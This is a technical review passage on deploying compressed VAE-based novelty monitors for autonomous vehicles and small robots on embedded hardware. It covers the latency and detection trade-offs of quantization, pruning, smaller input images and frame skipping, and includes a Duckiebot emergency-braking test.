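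| Flow encoder, one field | 8-bit | 31.7 ms | 26.6 ms | 58.3 ms | 2.4 MB |

The 8-bit rows differ from the others in processor as well as arithmetic. The β-VAE's network ran about 21 times faster, whereas Krishnamoorthi found that 8-bit networks ran two to three times faster when they stayed on a CPU. Most of the speed-up therefore probably comes from the accelerator, and an 8-bit encoder on the Pi alone would take much longer than 20.6 ms.

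Only the 8-bit β-VAE fits within the 33.3 ms frame period of a camera at 30 frames per second, and it uses 62% of that time. The 8-bit flow monitor can process 17 frames per second. Both figures assume that the Pi and the accelerator run only the monitor. A perception network on the same hardware would compete with the monitor for both devices.

### Why the decoder ran slower in 8 bits

The reconstruction detector took 42% longer to run after conversion to 8 bits. Part of the problem arose before the network reached the accelerator. The original network uses max-pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Its decoder reverses this with max-unpooling, which puts each value back in its original position and so needs a record of those positions. The conversion software could not pass that record from the encoder to the decoder, so Feng and colleagues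 removed the pooling and unpooling layers. This left much larger images for the next layer to process, and the floating-point model grew from 47.2 MB on the workstation to 101.0 MB on the Pi. Both Pi timings in the table are for this enlarged network, and the original might have taken less than 346.5 ms in floating point.

The Edge TPU can also run only a fixed list of operations. The manufacturer's documentation, Coral's *TensorFlow models on the Edge TPU*, explains that the compiler splits a network at the first unsupported operation. Everything before that operation runs on the accelerator, and everything from there on runs on the CPU, including operations the accelerator supports. Leaving even a small fraction of a network on the CPU can make the network ten times slower.

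In the reconstruction detector, most of the decoder's layers ran on the Pi's processor. The accelerator had to send its intermediate results back over USB 2.0, and Feng and colleagues conclude that this transfer used up the time the accelerator had saved on the encoder.

Memory may also have contributed to the slowdown, although the paper does not discuss it. According to Coral's *Edge TPU Compiler*, the chip has roughly 8 MB of memory for a network's weights and must fetch any excess from outside during each run. The 8-bit β-VAE and flow encoder fit easily, but the reconstruction model takes up 25.5 MB. USB 2.0 carries at most 60 MB per second, so fetching 10 MB of weights for each frame would take at least 167 ms, more than the whole slowdown of 145.5 ms. The amount actually fetched is unknown because the weights of decoder layers that run on the CPU do not need to cross the cable.

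Ng, Hanafy and colleagues report in *Collaborative Processing for Multi-Tenant Inference on Memory-Constrained Edge TPUs* that fetching weights took between 20.2% and 62.4% of the running time for image classifiers too large for the chip. They cut the mean running time by up to 63.8% by giving the last layers to the CPU, which ran them about as fast as the accelerator did. This approach may not suit a VAE decoder. Its last layers produce the full-size image rather than the small arrays that a classifier's last layers handle, and they contain a lot of parallel work, for which an accelerator is much better suited than a CPU.

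Designers can avoid some of these problems by choosing operations that the accelerator supports. Feng and colleagues replaced the exponential linear unit in their flow encoder, an activation function missing from Coral's list of supported operations, with the simpler ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Decoders often enlarge images with transposed convolution, which Coral supports from version 13 of its runtime software. A decoder built from supported layers and small enough for the chip might therefore run well in 8 bits. The 492 ms result applies only to one awkward network and one chain of conversion tools.

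### Optical flow as the bottleneck

Computing one flow field took 31.7 ms on the Pi in both versions, because this step is ordinary image processing that stays on the CPU. It accounted for 21% of the flow monitor's time in floating point and 54% in 8 bits. Even if the encoders took no time, the monitor could process only about 31 frames per second.

The encoders gained less from the accelerator than the β-VAE did, partly because the 8-bit version runs two networks in succession, one for horizontal and one for vertical motion. The two networks took 26.6 ms together, or about 13 ms each, close to the β-VAE's 10.7 ms.

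The CPU could compute optical flow for the next frame while the accelerator processes the current one. If the two did not slow each other down, throughput would rise from 17 to about 31 frames per second, but the response time would remain at least 58.3 ms. Optical flow would also keep the CPU almost fully occupied. Feng and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

### The loss in detection

Cutting the input from six flow fields to one made the monitor much less accurate. The table gives F1 for monitors trained on nuScenes, with the threshold set to catch 95% of novel inputs. All these results use floating point, so they do not include any loss from 8-bit arithmetic.

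| Test | Six flow fields | One flow field |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, artificial rain added to real images | 0.831 | 0.698 |
| Synthia, artificial rain added to the images | 0.959 | 0.706 |
| Synthia, rain from the simulator | 0.976 | 0.574 |
| Synthia, hazardous motion | 0.864 | 0.537 |

An F1 of 0.698 is close to chance here. The nuScenes test set had 480 ordinary images and 480 with rain, so a program that raised alarms at random on 95% of all the images would have an F1 of about 0.655.

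With one flow field, the monitor's precision on nuScenes rain was 0.554. Given equal numbers of ordinary and rainy frames, this means it flagged about 76% of the ordinary ones. With six flow fields, precision rose to 0.738 and the false-positive rate fell to about 34%, but at 30 frames per second that would still produce about ten false alarms every second. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more rain.

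The β-VAE, the fastest monitor on the Pi, did even worse in this test. Its precision was 0.504, which corresponds to false alarms on about 93% of ordinary frames. The reconstruction detector in its original form, with pooling layers, was too slow for the Pi but detected rain in these images better than either of the fast detectors. Its precision of 0.653 corresponds to false alarms on about 50% of ordinary frames.

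These results look very different from the 97% F1 that Ramakrishna and colleagues reported for the β-VAE, but the tests also differed. Their monitor combined 20 frames before each decision, and they trained and tested it on a few scenes from one simulator. Feng and colleagues scored each input separately, on real streets by day and night. Combining frames would probably help their monitors too, but it cannot make a monitor reliable if its score hardly differs between familiar and novel frames.

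Quantization caused a further loss, which Feng and colleagues describe as small for all three monitors but larger than is usual for image classifiers, citing one whose accuracy fell only from 80.1% to 79.5%. They suggest that converting the encoder's integer outputs back to real numbers lost some precision, and a latent score uses those rounded means and variances directly.

Clipping is another possible cause, since Feng and colleagues set the 8-bit ranges with the training images alone, and any value outside a range is replaced by the nearest limit. Suppose the mean of one latent variable stays between −2 and 2 on those images and a novel frame pushes it to 4. The 8-bit encoder would output 2, and the mean's contribution to the KL divergence would fall from 8 to 2. Including some unusual images when setting the ranges would reduce the clipping but make each integer step coarser. A later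 paper, *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (2024), adds pruning to quantization for encoder-only detectors, and a summary by Duckietown (2025), a small-robot platform, reports only minor drops in accuracy.

Restoring the six flow fields would probably improve detection more than refining the 8-bit conversion. Feng and colleagues propose keeping earlier flow fields in a buffer, so that the Pi computes only one new field per frame instead of spending 190 ms on all six. But their six-field encoder uses three-dimensional convolution, which combines neighbouring moments as well as neighbouring pixels, and the only convolution on Coral's list of supported operations is two-dimensional. Designers would have to feed the six fields to a two-dimensional network as separate channels and retrain it. The seven frames needed to compute six fields would span about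 350 ms at the Pi's 17 frames per second, instead of 240 ms at 25 frames per second, so objects would move further between frames.

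## Shrinking the input image and the network on a Jetson Nano

Besides dropping the decoder, engineers can speed up a VAE monitor by giving it a smaller image or removing parts of its network. Two studies tried these options on the Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer whose four-core processor and graphics processor (GPU) share 2 GB of memory. In one monitor, a smaller image cut the arithmetic by more than 98% but the response time by only 37.5%. In another, removing layers cut the response time by 20% to 28%.

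### Choosing the image with a genetic search

Yuhas and colleagues started from the encoder-only β-VAE monitor of Ramakrishna and colleagues, which resizes each camera image to 224 × 224 pixels in colour. To find an input image that needs less computation, they used a genetic algorithm, which recombines the best settings found so far and changes some of them at random. Each setting specified the image width, colour or grey, and the interpolation method used to compute the smaller image's pixels. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest original pixel, while bilinear and bicubic interpolation blend several.

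Separate searches covered image widths of 3 to 76, 77 to 150 and 151 to 224 pixels, so that large images could not displace the faster, smaller ones. Each search ran for 16 generations of five combinations, so together they could try at most 240 of the 1,332 possible combinations.

The images came from small Duckietown robots driving through a model town on an 8 m track in a laboratory, with five different backgrounds. A program then added artificial rain and changed the brightness. Rain strengths up to 0.003 counted as familiar, and strengths from 0.004 to 0.01 counted as novel. The search ranked each setting by its fitness, the harmonic mean of its AUROC for brightness, $A_b$, and its AUROC for rain, $A_r$:

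$$F = \frac{2 A_b A_r}{A_b + A_r}$$

The table shows the winner of each search and the original monitor, in 32-bit floating point and after conversion to fewer bits. The last column is calculated from the encoder's published layer sizes.

| Image width | Colour | Interpolation | Fitness, 32-bit | Fitness, 16-bit | Fitness, 8-bit | Multiply-adds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 pixels | grey | bilinear | 0.802 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 19 million |
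| 86 pixels | grey | nearest | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.834 | 157 million |
| 212 pixels | grey | nearest | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 943 million |
| 224 pixels (original) | colour | bilinear | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.836 | 1,168 million |

All three winners use grey images, so colour apparently adds little when the novelty is rain or brightness. Yuhas and colleagues suggest that nearest-neighbour interpolation helped in the larger images because it keeps the edges of raindrops sharp. The 212-pixel winner's lead of 0.006 over the original is too small to mean much. The search selected each winner for its high score, and the paper doesn't mention confirming that score on separate images, so all three scores are probably slightly too high.

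A single fitness value can also hide a complete failure on one condition. With colour images 26 pixels wide, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.823 for brightness but only 0.5 for rain, which is chance, yet its fitness was still 0.62. Shrinking the image may have erased the rain. Each pixel in the 26-pixel-wide image covers about 74 pixels of the 224-pixel-wide version, so averaging them almost removes a thin streak but preserves overall brightness.

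But lost detail cannot be the whole explanation, because the 29-pixel winner did much better with only three more pixels of width, which add hardly any detail. Its fitness of 0.802 would require an AUROC of at least 0.67 for rain, even if its AUROC for brightness were 1. The difference probably comes from colour, interpolation or luck in training, since nothing forces any latent variable to respond to rain. Engineers who shrink the image would need to test every kind of novelty separately, and preferably retrain several times at the same size.

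### Sixty times less arithmetic, 37.5% less time

Most of the encoder's work takes place in its four convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image. The number of multiply-adds in one such layer is

$$H \times W \times k^2 \times C_{\text{in}} \times C_{\text{out}}$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of its output, $k$ is the width of the filter, and $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output channels. The layers have 128, 64, 32 and 16 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, and a pooling step after each one halves the height and width. At 224 pixels, the second layer alone needs 112 × 112 × 9 × 128 × 64, or 925 million multiply-adds, which is 79% of the total. The layers after the convolutions add only about 9 million.

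Computation grows with the area of the image, so going from 224 to 29 pixels cuts the total from about 1.17 billion operations to 19 million, a factor of 62. Dropping colour contributes little to this because it only reduces the first layer's computation, by two thirds, which saves about 10% of the total at 224 pixels.

Yuhas and colleagues report that the response time fell by 37.5% while the monitor kept 96.5% of its original AUROC. Only the 29-pixel, 32-bit monitor matches the 96.5% figure (0.802/0.831 = 0.965). They do not name the processor, but it was probably the Jetson's GPU, because a CPU would spend more of its time on the arithmetic and its response time would have fallen further.

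Suppose the response time has a fixed part and a part proportional to the number of multiply-adds. If cutting the multiply-adds by a factor of 62 shortens the response time by 37.5%, the proportional part was 38% of the original time and the fixed part 62%. Eliminating the encoder's arithmetic entirely would therefore shorten the response time by only 38%.

The fixed part probably includes resizing the camera image, moving data between programs, starting each operation on the GPU and computing the alarm from the scores. Some of it may not be strictly fixed, because small layers leave many of the GPU's computing units idle. Either way, most of the benefit comes from the first reduction in size. According to the same model, the 86-pixel monitor would save about 33%. Its 8-bit version has a fitness of 0.834, slightly above the original's, so 86 pixels looks like a better choice than 29 in these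 tests.

The 37.5% reduction may understate the benefit of the smaller image on a computer that also runs a perception network, because the two programs compete mainly for the GPU. If most of the fixed part of the monitor's execution time is spent outside the GPU, its GPU time fell by much more than 37.5%. The paper does not report GPU and non-GPU time separately.

### Fewer bits and more processes

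On the Jetson's GPU, the 16-bit version of the monitor responded more slowly than the 32-bit version in two of the three software arrangements, probably because the program spent time converting its data to 16 bits. With small images, the 8-bit version on the Jetson's CPU was faster than the GPU versions. This could be useful in a vehicle, because running the monitor on the CPU leaves the GPU free for the perception network.

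Before converting the β-VAE to 8 bits, the designers had to replace an activation function that the Edge TPU does not support. They used ReLU, which never outputs a negative number. Because the encoder output the logarithm of each variance, it could no longer represent a variance below 1, and its latent variables stopped separating rain from brightness. The designers fixed this by making the encoder output the variance itself, which also gave a higher mutual information gap than the original network had.

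The three software arrangements used ROS 2, which passes messages between a robot's programs. One ran each stage of the monitor as a separate process, so the encoder could work on one frame while an earlier stage prepared the next. The other two ran the whole monitor in one process, one with a single thread and the other with several. Separate processes gave the slowest responses on all the hardware tested and no higher throughput. Yuhas and colleagues suspect that the Jetson ran short of memory and the processes had to wait while it moved data to and from storage. Separate processes might work better on a computer with more memory.

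They also tested Feng and colleagues' optical-flow monitor, this time stacking the six flow fields as channels of a two-dimensional network. This version can run on the Edge TPU, and it detected artificial rain and snow in the model town almost perfectly.

| Flow input | Fitness, 32-bit | Fitness, 16-bit | Fitness, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 64, six fields | 0.942 | 0.929 | 0.904 |
| 96 × 128, six fields | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
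| 120 × 160, six fields | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.982 |
| 120 × 160, six fields (original) | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.979 |

Unlike the β-VAE, the flow monitor became less accurate with fewer bits in every case. The best reported result is a 51.2% shorter response time with a 0.7% loss of AUROC, which matches the 96 × 128 version in 8 bits. The program resizes each frame before it computes the optical flow, so shrinking the image leaves both the flow calculation and the encoders with 36% fewer pixels to process.

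The original flow monitor took 121 ms on the CPU of a Raspberry Pi 4, or about 8 frames per second. With no other programs running, the Jetson ran it at 20 frames per second and the 8-bit 48 × 64 version at 40. The near-perfect detection is unlikely to carry over to real roads. When Feng and colleagues added artificial rain to real street images, their six-field monitor flagged about a third of the ordinary frames.

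### Quantizing the network and keeping the image

In *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024) compressed only the network and kept the image size unchanged, because shrinking the image may discard useful information. They tested the β-VAE monitor on images from one outdoor and three indoor model tracks under real lighting, treating low and medium brightness as familiar and high brightness as novel. Before compression, the monitor detected 95.5% of the novel samples, with a false-positive rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.852.

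They compared three ways of quantizing it to 8 bits, which differ in how they set the range of values that the integers cover:

| Method | How it sets the ranges of layer outputs | Execution time | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic quantization | from the current frame, during each run | 90.4 ms | 18.34 MB |
| Static quantization | in advance, from sample images | 56.1 ms | 17.75 MB |
| Quantization-aware training | in advance, while the network trains with simulated rounding | 57.5 ms | 17.76 MB |

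None of these versions can process every frame at 20 frames per second, even when nothing else is running on the processor. At 10 frames per second, the statically quantized version would take 56% of the time available for each frame.

The dynamically quantized version probably kept its convolutions in floating point, which may be why it took longer, since convolutions account for more than 99% of the encoder's multiply-adds. The dynamic version's file is 0.59 MB larger than the static one's, and storing the roughly 200,000 convolutional weights of the encoder and decoder in four bytes each instead of one would add 0.60 MB. Bansal and colleagues instead attribute the longer time to computing the ranges during each run.

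Akyol, Szeląg and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices*, found a similar pattern with heart recordings on a Raspberry Pi 4. Dynamic quantization made an autoencoder without convolutions 75% smaller and 1.8 times faster. Their convolution-heavy VAE became 53% smaller and ran in 16.6 ms instead of 21.0 ms. Its AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.794. If the convolutions stayed in floating point there too, this small loss does not show that a fully 8-bit VAE would detect anomalies as well.

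This also affects the main speed claim for the β-VAE, a 38% cut in execution time with a 1% loss of AUROC. The 38% equals the difference in execution time between static and dynamic quantization, and the paper gives no time for the 32-bit original. If the dynamic version did most of its arithmetic in floating point, it is a reasonable stand-in for the original, but the 38% is still an estimate of the gain.

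Whether 8-bit arithmetic is faster depends on the processor and the software. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran the same image classifier with the same software on four CPUs. The 8-bit version was 1.8 and 2.1 times faster on the two CPUs that have instructions for 8-bit dot products, and about 1.7 times slower on the two that lack them. The Jetson Nano's Cortex-A57 cores are too old to have these instructions, yet static quantization did well on them. Shin's result therefore applies to one software library, and engineers have to time their own combination of processor and software.

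### Removing weights and layers

Pruning removes the weights that contribute least to a network's output. Bansal and colleagues set the smallest weights throughout the β-VAE to zero. The total loss, which combines the reconstruction error with the KL term, stayed level until about 60% of the weights were zero, but AUROC dropped significantly after about 50%. Scattered zeros make a network easier to store but not necessarily faster, because an ordinary program still multiplies by them. Bansal and colleagues therefore relied on removing whole layers to save time.

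The paper used knowledge distillation to replace the layers it removed, training a smaller "student" network to imitate the original "teacher". The teacher had 17 million parameters and took up 67.4 MB. Removing one fully connected layer, in which every input feeds every output, left a student with about 7 million parameters that took up 26.7 MB. A second student, without the encoder's last convolutional layer, had only 400,000 parameters and took up 1.6 MB, but it detected novelty less well than the larger student. The paper takes this as evidence that the convolutional layer matters, but the smaller student also lost nearly all of its fully connected weights, which could equally explain the result.

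These parameter counts include the decoder, which the monitor does not use on the road. They are also a poor guide to speed. The only fully connected layer whose removal would bring the count down to 7 million is the one with 2,048 outputs, and it accounts for less than 1% of the encoder's multiply-adds. The 7-million-parameter student should therefore run at almost the same speed as the teacher. The paper reports the memory use of both students but not their execution times.

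Bansal and colleagues combined the techniques in a procedure that produces a 16-bit network for the GPU and an 8-bit one for the CPU:

1. Set half of the weights to zero and find the layer with the largest share of zeros.
2. Remove that layer and train the smaller network as a student.
3. Repeat until detection falls below a chosen limit, then go back to the last acceptable student.
4. Prune that student as far as the limit allows, trying different percentages by repeated halving.

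The full procedure was demonstrated on the optical-flow monitor, whose encoders have four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. With the minimum AUROC set to 0.9, the search kept only two convolutional layers. Execution time fell by 20% on the GPU and 28% on the CPU, and AUROC stayed within 5% of the original.

The saving is small for a network that lost three of its five layers because the first two layers, which process the largest images, do most of the computation. By a rough count, they perform 70% to 85% of the multiply-adds, depending on how the network treats the borders of the image. Yuhas and colleagues achieved a larger saving with less loss of AUROC by reducing the input to 96 × 128 pixels and using 8 bits. The comparison is approximate because the two studies used different starting sizes and measured different times. Still, for networks like these it makes sense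 to try a smaller image first.

### Why reconstruction loss is a poor guide

In these experiments, a compressed monitor's training loss did not predict its detection quality. Dynamic quantization gave the lowest loss of the three 8-bit methods, but quantization-aware training gave the highest AUROC, higher even than the uncompressed monitor's. If the loss did predict detection quality, engineers could test a compressed monitor more easily, because the loss can be computed from familiar images alone.

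Compression can raise a monitor's loss without lowering its AUROC. One reason is that the β-VAE monitor does not use the reconstructed image, so compression can blur the decoder's pictures without changing the latent score. Another is that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If familiar frames score 1 and 2, novel frames score 4 and 5, and compression adds 3 to every score, the loss rises sharply, but every novel frame still scores higher than every familiar one, so the AUROC remains 1. Bansal and colleagues saw this in the optical-flow monitor, where removing layers raised the KL divergence of familiar and novel samples by similar amounts.

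The shift would still matter in a vehicle, because the monitor compares each score with a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 3, the monitor in the example made no errors before compression and would flag every frame afterwards. The calibration images therefore have to be run again, this time through the compressed network, before the monitor is used. Yuhas and colleagues did this for their 8-bit β-VAE and suggest that the new calibration may partly explain its higher fitness.

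The loss can fall even when the monitor gets worse. When Bansal and colleagues set about 90% of the flow monitor's weights to zero, the KL divergence dropped for all samples. The encoder's outputs then hardly depended on the image, so familiar and novel frames received similar scores and AUROC fell sharply.

### Recent evidence on quantized novelty detectors

Later research confirms that quantization can slightly improve novelty detection or make it worse, depending on the configuration. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 8,000 quantized versions of CLIP and similar networks, which learn from captioned images. Its explanation is that rounding masks weak, fine-grained features and makes the network rely on strong, coarse ones. If this also holds for VAEs, it might explain why the small β-VAE monitors improved in 8 bits, but it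 would also mean that quantization makes small objects harder to detect.

In the CLIP experiments, novelty detection performance had a correlation of 0.994 with classification accuracy. For such networks, engineers can therefore treat a drop in accuracy as a warning that novelty detection has probably worsened too. A VAE does not classify images, so its designers need to test it with novel images instead.

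Badly chosen ranges can seriously reduce detection quality. In *EdgeZSAD*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a detector of manufacturing defects on Qualcomm accelerators and found that the conversion software gave one group of values ranges 2 to 36 times wider than necessary. In the first block of the network, this left those values only about 43 of the 255 integer steps. Setting the ranges separately recovered 90% to 98% of the lost detection quality without retraining. A similar fault in a VAE encoder would make its means and variances less precise, and engineers could miss it if they checked only that the network still ran.

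AUROC may also barely change when detection drops at the very low false-positive rates that a vehicle needs. *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (2026) checked for such a drop in a detector of unusual particle collisions. Quantization-aware training in 8 bits changed the detector's AUROC by at most 0.06 percentage points, and detection did not drop systematically at false-positive rates as low as 0.001%, which would be about one false alarm per hour at 30 frames per second. Neither of the Jetson studies reports detection in that range.

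Results from one processor may not hold exactly on another. Shin found that the same 8-bit classifier, with identical scales, chose a different class for about 4% of images when the processors used different integer routines, even though its overall accuracy hardly changed. In a novelty monitor, such differences would mostly affect frames close to the threshold. It is safest to run the calibration images on the type of processor the vehicle will use.

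### Tuning on the novelty used for testing

Both studies needed novel samples to choose their settings. The genetic search maximised AUROC on artificial rain and brightness changes, and Bansal and colleagues stopped removing layers when AUROC on known kinds of novelty fell below their limit. They acknowledge that the novelty a robot meets may not come from the distribution they assumed. The reported losses therefore apply to kinds of novelty the designers had chosen, while a monitor on the road also has to detect kinds for which nobody collected samples.

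Such tuning can remove information that the monitor needs. A grey 29-pixel image is enough to detect a change in brightness, but not novelty that consists only of colour. Small objects disappear too. With a 60° field of view, a person 0.5 m wide and 30 m away is about three pixels wide in a 224-pixel image and less than half a pixel wide in a 29-pixel one. Neither study tested unfamiliar objects, and Yuhas and colleagues list them as future work.

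The uncompressed β-VAE monitor was also far from reliable enough for a car. At 30 frames per second, a 25% false-positive rate would mean between seven and eight false alarms every second. Compression that keeps AUROC within 1% of the original also preserves this problem.

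## A robot whose monitor skips frames

A monitor that takes longer than one frame period to score a frame has to skip frames. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) used such a monitor to trigger emergency braking on a small robot. The robot stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs and hit an obstacle in the other five. In each of those five, a frame taken before the collision scored above the alarm threshold, but the score came too late for the robot to stop.

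### The braking test

The robot was a Duckiebot with a Raspberry Pi 3B+, the same type of board Feng and colleagues used to time their monitors. Its camera took 30 frames per second, and a lane-following program steered five times per second. The program used ordinary edge detection because the board had too little computing power for a second neural network. The monitor used the latent score of a β-VAE trained on 2,350 nuScenes street images and then on 620 images of the test track.

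Each run began with the robot 70 cm from an obstacle in its lane. The robot drove towards the obstacle until the monitor raised an alarm and the motor program stopped the wheels. Duckietown's *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* gives the length of the "risk zone", within which the robot had to stop, as 60 cm. There were ten runs with each of four kinds of obstacle. A second Duckiebot under the obstacle filmed the approach, so measuring the stopping time put no extra load on the first robot's processor.

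The monitor always took the newest frame and dropped the older ones that had arrived while it was busy. Its median execution time was about 0.54 s (printed in the paper as "542sec", evidently meaning milliseconds), so it processed roughly one frame in 16. Queuing the other frames would have been far worse, because after four seconds the monitor would have finished only seven frames, all from the first fifth of a second.

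The monitor ran 288 times in total, or about seven times per run, though only twice in one run. The median distance left between the robot and the obstacle was 14.5 cm.

The success rate of 87.5% depends on a very low threshold. The monitor raised an alarm whenever a frame scored above the 80th percentile of familiar images, so about one familiar frame in five would trigger a stop. On an empty track, this would cause a false alarm every 2.7 s on average. All 40 runs had an obstacle, so the test could not measure how often the robot would stop on an empty track. In two runs, the robot stopped before the obstacle entered the risk zone.

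### Slow runs before the collisions

The five collisions were mainly a timing problem. In some of them, the camera captured the high-scoring frame earlier than in some runs that ended safely. Most of the delay came from running the monitor, while passing images and motor commands between programs took very little time. The table shows the monitor's last two execution times before each collision.

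| Collision | Second-to-last execution | Last execution | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 s | 1.33 s | 2.53 s |
| 2 | 0.72 s | 0.85 s | 1.57 s |
| 3 | 0.89 s | 0.83 s | 1.72 s |
| 4 | 0.66 s | 0.62 s | 1.29 s |
| 5 | 0.75 s | 1.07 s | 1.82 s |

All ten times are above the median. Two consecutive executions matter because the obstacle may become recognisable just after the monitor has taken a frame, and the monitor must finish that frame before starting a new one. Two median executions take 1.08 s, but the two before the first collision took 2.53 s.

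The paper does not give the robot's speed, but seven executions over a drive of about 55 cm suggest roughly 0.14 m/s. At that speed, the robot would have travelled about 20 cm in the extra 1.45 s before the first collision, more than the usual gap of 14.5 cm. In the fourth collision, the extra time was only 0.2 s, or about 3 cm, so slow execution alone probably doesn't explain that collision. The score may have risen late.

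The median doesn't show this problem because a single slow execution at the wrong moment can cause a crash. *Quality at the Tail of Machine Learning Inference* (2022) proposes measuring a network's accuracy under a time limit, which it calls tail quality. Measured this way, the Duckiebot's monitor detected the obstacle in 35 of 40 runs, compared with all 40 when there was no time limit.

Driving performance can also drop sharply as delay grows. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* added artificial delays to networks that steer a vehicle. The networks completed at least 91% of routes with delays of up to 100 ms, but at most about 8% with a delay of 200 ms. A monitor is outside the steering loop and can tolerate more delay, but its result also becomes useless once the car can no longer brake in time.

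*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from several chip makers, therefore ranks systems for driving tasks by their 99.9th-percentile latency instead of their median. Only one run in 1,000 takes longer than this, which at 30 frames per second happens about every 33 s. Shojaei and colleagues chose this percentile as a compromise, since a stricter one would take weeks to measure instead of about a day. The Duckiebot's 288 executions are far too few to estimate a 99.9th percentile.

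### What a real-time operating system would change

The Duckiebot ran a standard version of Linux, which can make an urgent program wait while other programs run. Yuhas and colleagues suspect that these waits caused some of the slow executions. A real-time operating system limits such waits by letting the most urgent program interrupt almost anything else. Giving the monitor priority in this way would not shorten its computation, and the lane follower would have to wait instead.

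In a follow-up, *Demo Abstract*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022) installed a real-time version of Linux on a Duckiebot with a Jetson Nano. The robot ran an optical-flow monitor, a lane follower and a small YOLO object detector together, with falling confetti as snow. The monitor's mean execution time was about 53 ms, with a standard deviation of 39 ms, but its response time still reached almost 800 ms when all three programs were running. The robot stopped in time and the lane follower met its deadlines, but the object detector slowed down drastically. They believe that the processor was almost fully busy and that memory had run out. A shortage of memory, which a real-time scheduler can't fix, was also the suspected problem in the earlier Jetson tests.

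Real-time scheduling may also help less when the monitor runs on a graphics processor (GPU). Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, tested several scheduling policies on a Jetson AGX Xavier with a real-time kernel. When YOLOv3 ran alone, the standard deviation of its latency was 2% of the mean. With a second network running, it rose to 15% under the default policy and to 14–15% under two real-time policies with the highest priority. A third, deadline-based policy did worse. Liu and colleagues point out that a program cannot interrupt work already running on the GPU, however high its CPU priority.

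The running time of some networks also depends on the image. In the same study, a lane detector called LaneNet took 82 ms on average, but its slowest and fastest runs differed by 282 ms. Such networks first propose possible objects or lane pixels and then process each proposal, so a busy scene takes longer. A VAE performs the same arithmetic on every image, so its slow runs probably come from other programs and the state of the hardware. Engineers can control these more easily than the traffic.

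### The delay from checking every k-th frame

Engineers can also skip frames on a fixed schedule. Suppose the camera runs at $f$ frames per second, the monitor processes every $k$-th frame, and each execution takes a time $C$. In the worst case, the novelty appears just after a processed frame. The next one arrives $k/f$ later, and its result takes another $C$, so the longest delay is

$$L = \frac{k}{f} + C$$

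If the alarm requires $m$ high scores in a row, the monitor must wait for $m - 1$ more processed frames:

$$L = \frac{mk}{f} + C$$

Both formulas assume that every novel frame scores above the threshold and that no backlog builds up. The table uses 30 frames per second, an execution time of 50 ms and a speed of 100 km/h.

| Frames processed | Share of one processor | Longest delay, one high score | Longest delay, three in a row |
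|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 150% | 83 ms (2.3 m) | 150 ms (4.2 m) |
| Every 2nd | 75% | 117 ms (3.2 m) | 250 ms (6.9 m) |
| Every 5th | 30% | 217 ms (6.0 m) | 550 ms (15 m) |
| Every 10th | 15% | 383 ms (10.6 m) | 1,050 ms (29 m) |

The first row requires two processors working on alternate frames, because a 50 ms execution does not fit into a 33.3 ms frame period. On a single processor, this monitor can process at most every second frame, which adds less than a metre to the robot's travel. The average delay is shorter than the worst case by half the interval between processed frames, since novelty rarely starts at the worst moment.

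Skipping frames and requiring several high scores each add a fairly small delay, but together their delays multiply. Suppose a car could recognise an obstacle from 120 m away and needs 96 m to brake from 100 km/h, decelerating at 4 m/s². That leaves 24 m for all delays. Checking every tenth frame uses 10.6 m of it. If the monitor also needs three high scores in a row, its delay alone could use 29 m, and the car would hit the obstacle.

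The monitor could instead check every tenth frame until one scores high, then process the newest frames without a pause. The third score would arrive after about 0.48 s, or 13 m, rather than 1.05 s. But scores from such closely spaced frames filter out fewer false alarms.

Averaging scores over several frames can also delay detection. A baseline monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) averages its scores over five frames that span 0.4 s, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 11 m. The delay could be shorter if a very high score lifts the average above the threshold sooner.

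### Lasting and brief novelty

A monitor that skips frames can miss a brief event completely. If an event lasts $d$ seconds and starts at a random moment, the chance that at least one processed frame falls within it is

$$P = \min\left(1,\; \frac{d f}{k}\right)$$

because processed frames are $k/f$ seconds apart, and the event contains one only if it starts less than $d$ seconds before it. At 30 frames per second with every tenth frame processed, a 0.1 s event has a 30% chance of being in a processed frame, and any event of at least 0.33 s is certain to be in one. The monitor must still recognise it. If it detects 80% of novel frames, the chance of catching the 0.1 s event falls to 24%.

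Requiring $m$ high scores in a row makes short events much harder to catch. The event must contain $m$ processed frames, and the chance of that is $df/k - (m-1)$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. With three scores required and every tenth frame processed, the monitor can never catch an event shorter than 0.67 s. An event of 0.8 s has a 40% chance of containing three processed frames, and an event must last at least 1 s to be certain of containing them.

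Rain, dusk, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar district can last for minutes, so detecting them a third of a second later hardly matters. Cai and Koutsoukos's rain monitor took about a second to raise an alarm even though it was designed to process every frame. Processing only every tenth frame also reduces false alarms, from 18 to 1.8 per minute at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Spray from a lorry, glare between trees or a few corrupted images may pass before the monitor processes its next frame. A perception network can recover from some of these on its own, but a monitor meant to catch them has to process every frame or nearly every frame. An unfamiliar obstacle may stay in view for several seconds and still need a quick response. The Duckiebot's obstacles were visible from the start of every run, and the robot still hit five of them.

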